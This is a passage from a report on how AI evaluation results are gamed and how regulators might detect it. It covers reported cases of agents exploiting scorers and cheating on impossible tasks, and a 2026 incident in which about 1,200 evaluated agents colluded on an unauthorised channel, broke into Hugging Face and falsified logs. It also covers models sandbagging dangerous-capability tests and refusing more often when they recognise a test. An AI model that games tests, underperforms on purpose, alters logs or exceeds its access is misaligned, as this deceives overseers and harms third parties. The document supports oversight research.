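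Each real score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is normal chance variation. A company that publishes only its best result therefore reports a score inflated by luck. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points above their average.

A developer could also get past a release condition by testing many versions of a model. Suppose a model's true refusal rate for dangerous requests is 93.5%, and the rule requires 95% on a test of 400 requests. The model has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. If the developer can test ten equally safe versions, each on a separate sample of requests, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%.

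Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every result permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. A regulator could also require developers to register each version before testing it and to report every result. Running many tests but reporting few is a sign of selective reporting, and the regulator needs the testers' own records to detect it.

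Repeated testing also reveals the questions to developers. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's test prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A regulator with a secret test should therefore run it where the developer can't record the questions, or replace the questions after a few uses.

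### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

A company can also submit a version that it doesn't release. In April 2025, Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, in an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, but people could only download a different version. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In these, the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025).

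LMArena then tested the version Meta had released, which came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta had labelled the other version experimental, and the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But Meta had not made clear that the score did not apply to the public model. Yann LeCun later told the *Financial Times*, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

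Retesting the released model exposed the difference within about a week. A regulator can detect a substitution by recording a digital fingerprint of the model it tests and checking that the released model matches. The rule also has to forbid substitutions explicitly, or a company can defend itself as Meta could.

Some companies have gone further than choosing a favourable version. Terminal-Bench, a leaderboard for agents that work through a command line, removed OpenBlock's agent because it contained encrypted solutions. OpenBlock apologised publicly. Another company, QuantFlow, included the test files with its agent and said this was an accident. The organisers now require full logs of every successful attempt and use an AI judge to check them. They give a zero to any attempt that exploits a loophole and immediately remove a submission if its maker cheated. Removal may deter a start-up that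 wants publicity, but it would be a weak penalty for a company trying to avoid months of regulatory delay.

### Test questions in the training data

A model's training data can contain test questions or answers by accident, because developers collect data from public websites that host many benchmarks. This is called contamination. *Test of Time* (2025) describes two common checks for it. Testers can reword the questions and see whether the score falls, or compare the model's results on questions published before and after its training data ends. Both checks are indirect, because most leading developers do not publish their training data.

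The best-studied case is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original human solution or exact details of the task description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a detail missing from the instructions, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the detail from the project's release notes. Passing a task with an unstated requirement is therefore a useful warning sign of memorization.

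These findings show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated this by rewording the task descriptions, renaming parts of the software, and rearranging or rewriting code without changing what it did. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points on the disguised tasks.

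To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues also disguised tasks created after the models' release. The models needed more steps on these, but their scores did not fall, so the drop on the older tasks probably reflects lost familiarity. The four models included small, cheap ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, and the effect could be larger or smaller for the strongest models. With drops of this size, a model that scores 76% on the public tasks might score anywhere from about 62% to 70% on disguised ones, which could put it on either side of a 65% threshold.

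Memorisation can also show in how consistent a model's answers are. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) assumes that a model that has memorised a solution will repeat it in separate sessions, while one that works it out will give varied answers. It also cites an earlier finding that, for about a third of successful SWE-bench solutions, the answer was in the task's text or comments. In those cases, a model could copy the answer even if its training data were clean.

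New questions reduce contamination but do not eliminate it. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 software projects created after three models' reported training cut-offs. It found strong signs of memorisation in 68 to 82 of them, depending on the model, because new projects can reuse old code and documentation. A test at the usual 5% error rate would flag about 29 projects by chance, so the number of memorised projects is probably nearer 40 to 55.

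### Hidden questions and statistical checks

A regulator can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on public and hidden questions of equal difficulty. Suppose a model scores 82% on 200 public questions and 70% on 200 hidden ones. The gap is about 2.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. With only 50 hidden questions, the same gap would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is inconclusive. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the authority keep hidden test sets alongside the public benchmarks. If the two scores differ clearly, the rule should use the score on the hidden questions.

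Statistical checks for traces of training on a test are weaker evidence. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that these checks often did little better than chance on reasoning models. A clean result therefore does not show that a model never saw the questions.

Developers sometimes remove suspicious tasks themselves. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes how Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. This is better than ignoring memorisation, but it means each developer reports scores from a slightly different test. For a legal threshold, the regulator should choose which tasks to exclude and apply the same exclusions to every model, including the reference model.

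Keeping benchmark questions out of training data, when it works, takes less effort than detecting gamed scores later. OpenAI recommends password-protecting benchmark files and adding distinctive markers so that developers can filter them out of training data. The markers help prevent accidental training on the questions but won't stop a developer that wants to train on them.

### Models that exploit the scoring

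An agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. NIST's *Background* counts this as cheating if it violates the tester's intent, even if the instructions did not forbid it, because the score is misleading either way. It cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, so any pass meant the model had cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

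Many benchmarks are easy to exploit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an AI system that searches agent benchmarks for weaknesses. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. This is evidence of what a model could do if it looked for flaws, but ordinary models may rarely look for them.

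CAISI searched the logs of its earlier tests to find out how often models cheat. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the problem, which added one percentage point to its score. But CAISI's results for CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, covered only 15 tasks, so each was worth almost seven points. Several models passed some of these tasks without using the intended flaw.

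Failed attempts to game the score were much more common than successful ones. Every model in CAISI's review of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, tried to guess an answer at least once, and none succeeded. CAISI ran these tests on models from 2025 or earlier, so the low success rates may not apply to current ones.

Benchmark designers can remove many of the flaws. Wang and colleagues used their system to find and repair weaknesses in four benchmarks that had no fatal design faults. The share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of the benchmarks had no exploitable tasks left after three rounds of repair. However, they used the same system to check the repairs, so a different attacker might still find exploits.

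CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that CAISI also now runs coding tests offline and limits cyber tests to approved websites and software installation. CAISI tells models the rules more clearly and recommends extra checks that the agent does not know about. A real attacker can use the internet, so a model tested without full access may score below its true ability.

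CAISI uses several AI reviewers to examine logs and has people check what they flag. The AI reviewers became more reliable when given the intended solution for comparison. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar work by the models' developer, which found weaknesses in all four agent benchmarks it used, repaired them, and then found no significant exploitation in its logs. This is encouraging, but the company was checking its own results.

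How to treat a flagged success depends on the rule. Scoring it as zero makes sense on a leaderboard or for a release condition. For a capability trigger, a zero could help keep a dangerous model below the cut-off, since a model that breaks a hacking test's scoring system has shown some hacking skill. The tester should close the loophole and rerun the task, and the regulator should examine how the model exploited it.

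### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. ExploitGym is a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

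The trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of benchmark errors. Within hours, they found a shortcut to the secret strings. But their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to read their logs and reject any string obtained that way, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with the evidence. That search led to the attack. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up the log check, so the shortcut would have worked.

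OpenAI first said that its agents had broken in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. It had good evidence for this, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. But METR had so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and its data was missing some of the activity.

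The case shows that log review can be unreliable when agents are able to alter the logs. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, although the changes METR saw were small. Expecting a log check did not stop the agents from cheating, and it led many of them to try to hide the cheating. Testers should record logs on a system that the agent cannot reach and compare them with independent records such as network traffic.

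Before a large run, testers should also confirm that every task has a solution. Deliberately impossible tasks are useful for detecting cheating, but testers should use only a few and run them in a well-isolated system. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A regulator could also refuse to count any score from an affected run until the developer has repeated the test.

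### Developers that keep a score low

No company is publicly known to have lowered a score to stay below a legal threshold. This is only weak evidence of good behaviour, because few such thresholds exist and a careful company would leave little trace. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe how a company could lower a score by changing the model so that it does worse on the test, or by testing it badly, but they report no cases of either.

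Experiments suggest that the first method is feasible. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while maintaining their performance on general tests, so customers who looked only at the general scores would not have noticed the change.

Hobbhahn and colleagues' claim that reputation discourages deliberate underperformance is reasonable if customers and the regulator see the same score, but weaker if they see different ones. Suppose a model scores 74% with its developer's best tools and 66% with a plain set-up, and the rule's threshold is 70%. The developer can advertise 74% and report 66% to the regulator, describing both tests accurately, without harming its reputation. Meta used a special version of a model for Chatbot Arena, which shows that a company may present different versions to different audiences, although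 Meta wanted a higher score.

Reputation deters gaming even less on tests of dangerous skills. Few customers choose a model for its knowledge of pathogens, and a low score may reassure them. They never see the results of secret tests.

A regulator could restore the deterrent by publishing the filed score next to the advertised one. It could also require the developer to hand over every result for the same test, including internal ones, and explain any large difference. These rules would not help if the developer never ran the test properly, so the regulator still needs to rerun some tests with its own methods.

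A score can be suspicious because it is too low. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses gets about 25 right on average and has less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting 12 or fewer. A score that low may mean that the model recognised correct answers and avoided them, but there can be other causes, such as the token limit that made DeepSeek-R1 score below chance on GPQA-diamond. A suspicious score is therefore a reason to rerun the test before accusing anyone. The same applies to a score far below what the model's results on related tests would predict.

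Hobbhahn and colleagues also mention whistleblowers, who may be the only way for outsiders to learn about better internal results. Such information can arrive late, as it did when LeCun spoke about Llama 4 while leaving the company. A confidential reporting channel and protection from dismissal would make it easier for employees to speak earlier.

Penalties need to be larger than the gain from cheating. Suppose delaying a release for a review would cost a company €50 million. If its annual turnover is €10 billion, it risks an EU fine of up to €300 million, so cheating loses money on average if the chance of the full fine is above one in six. A company with a turnover of €200 million risks at most €15 million. If a delay would cost that company €20 million, the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. The European Commission's power to restrict access to a model would be a stronger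 deterrent.

### Models that keep a score low

Models have underperformed in experiments without being told to. In 2024, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave models an arithmetic test and let them find a document stating that a score above 50% would lead to the removal of their mathematical skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when a high score had no such penalty. The set-up was artificial and made the incentive obvious, but it closely resembled a capability trigger.

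A model can react to being tested only if it recognises the test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would identify the test about 83% of the time, and people about 92%. Much of the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face incident was about the scorer, so they had also recognised that they were being scored.

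A model's ability to recognise test requests is a particular problem for safety tests. Suppose a model recognises 60% of the dangerous requests in a test as test items and refuses 99% of those, but refuses only 90% of the rest. Its score is $0.6 \times 99\% + 0.4 \times 90\%$, or 95.4%, so it passes a 95% release condition. In ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, it refuses only 90% of dangerous requests.

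A tester can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by comparing refusal rates between cases where its reasoning mentions a test and cases where it does not. This comparison misses any model that recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. More realistic tests, built from records of real use, give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but more capable models may find the clues that remain.

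Detecting deliberate underperformance is also difficult. In a 2025 exercise, AISI had one team train several models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and asked another team to identify them, which it could not do reliably. Further training on even one correct example brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been underperforming, so it is a poor way to prove that a model underperformed on purpose. It is still useful for a capability trigger, because the regulator should count a skill that so little training brings out. The tester needs permission to train a copy of the model, which developers rarely give outsiders.

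### Emissions tests in the laboratory and on the road

Car regulators have dealt with cars that could detect when they were being tested. For decades, regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, on a driving cycle that manufacturers knew in advance. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured three diesel cars on American roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which published the results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, and a BMW generally stayed within it.

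In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen cars detected the official laboratory emissions test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. Volkswagen had installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide, and the scandal has cost it more than €30 billion. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the problem, because the cars would have passed every time.

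Carmakers also widened the gap without illegal software, for example by testing under the most favourable conditions the rules allowed. The ICCT estimated that new European cars' actual carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by about 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017. In 2014, it found that a sample of diesel cars built to Euro 6, then the latest European standard, emitted on average about seven times the nitrogen oxide limit on the road.

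The EU responded with compulsory on-road tests, beginning with new car models in September 2017. It kept the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre but set a higher limit for the road, partly to allow for measurement error:

| Diesel cars, nitrogen oxides | Milligrams per kilometre |
|---|---|
| Laboratory limit | 80 |
| Average on the road in the ICCT's 2014 sample | About 560 |
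| On-road limit for new models from September 2017 | 168 |
| On-road limit for new models from January 2020 | 114 |

Later roadside measurements found that diesel cars approved under these rules emitted much less than earlier Euro 6 cars. The on-road tests set no limit on carbon dioxide, where a gap between official and actual emissions remained. In 2024, the European Commission reported data from fuel meters in cars registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figures, mainly because drivers charged them less often than the official calculation assumed.

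An AI regulator could copy the on-road test after a model's release by mixing test requests with everyday questions and sending them through ordinary customer accounts. If the model refused 96% of dangerous requests in the official test but only 88% of similar ones through these accounts, the regulator would have strong grounds for an investigation. The developer could also compare the official result with samples of real conversations, as the Commission did with fuel meters, as long as it protected users' privacy.

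Such checks are better suited to release conditions than to capability triggers. They can show how a model behaves in normal use, but normal users rarely use 50 million tokens on one task or try to build a weapon. To learn what a determined attacker could get from the model, the regulator would still need its own experts, full access and a large token budget.
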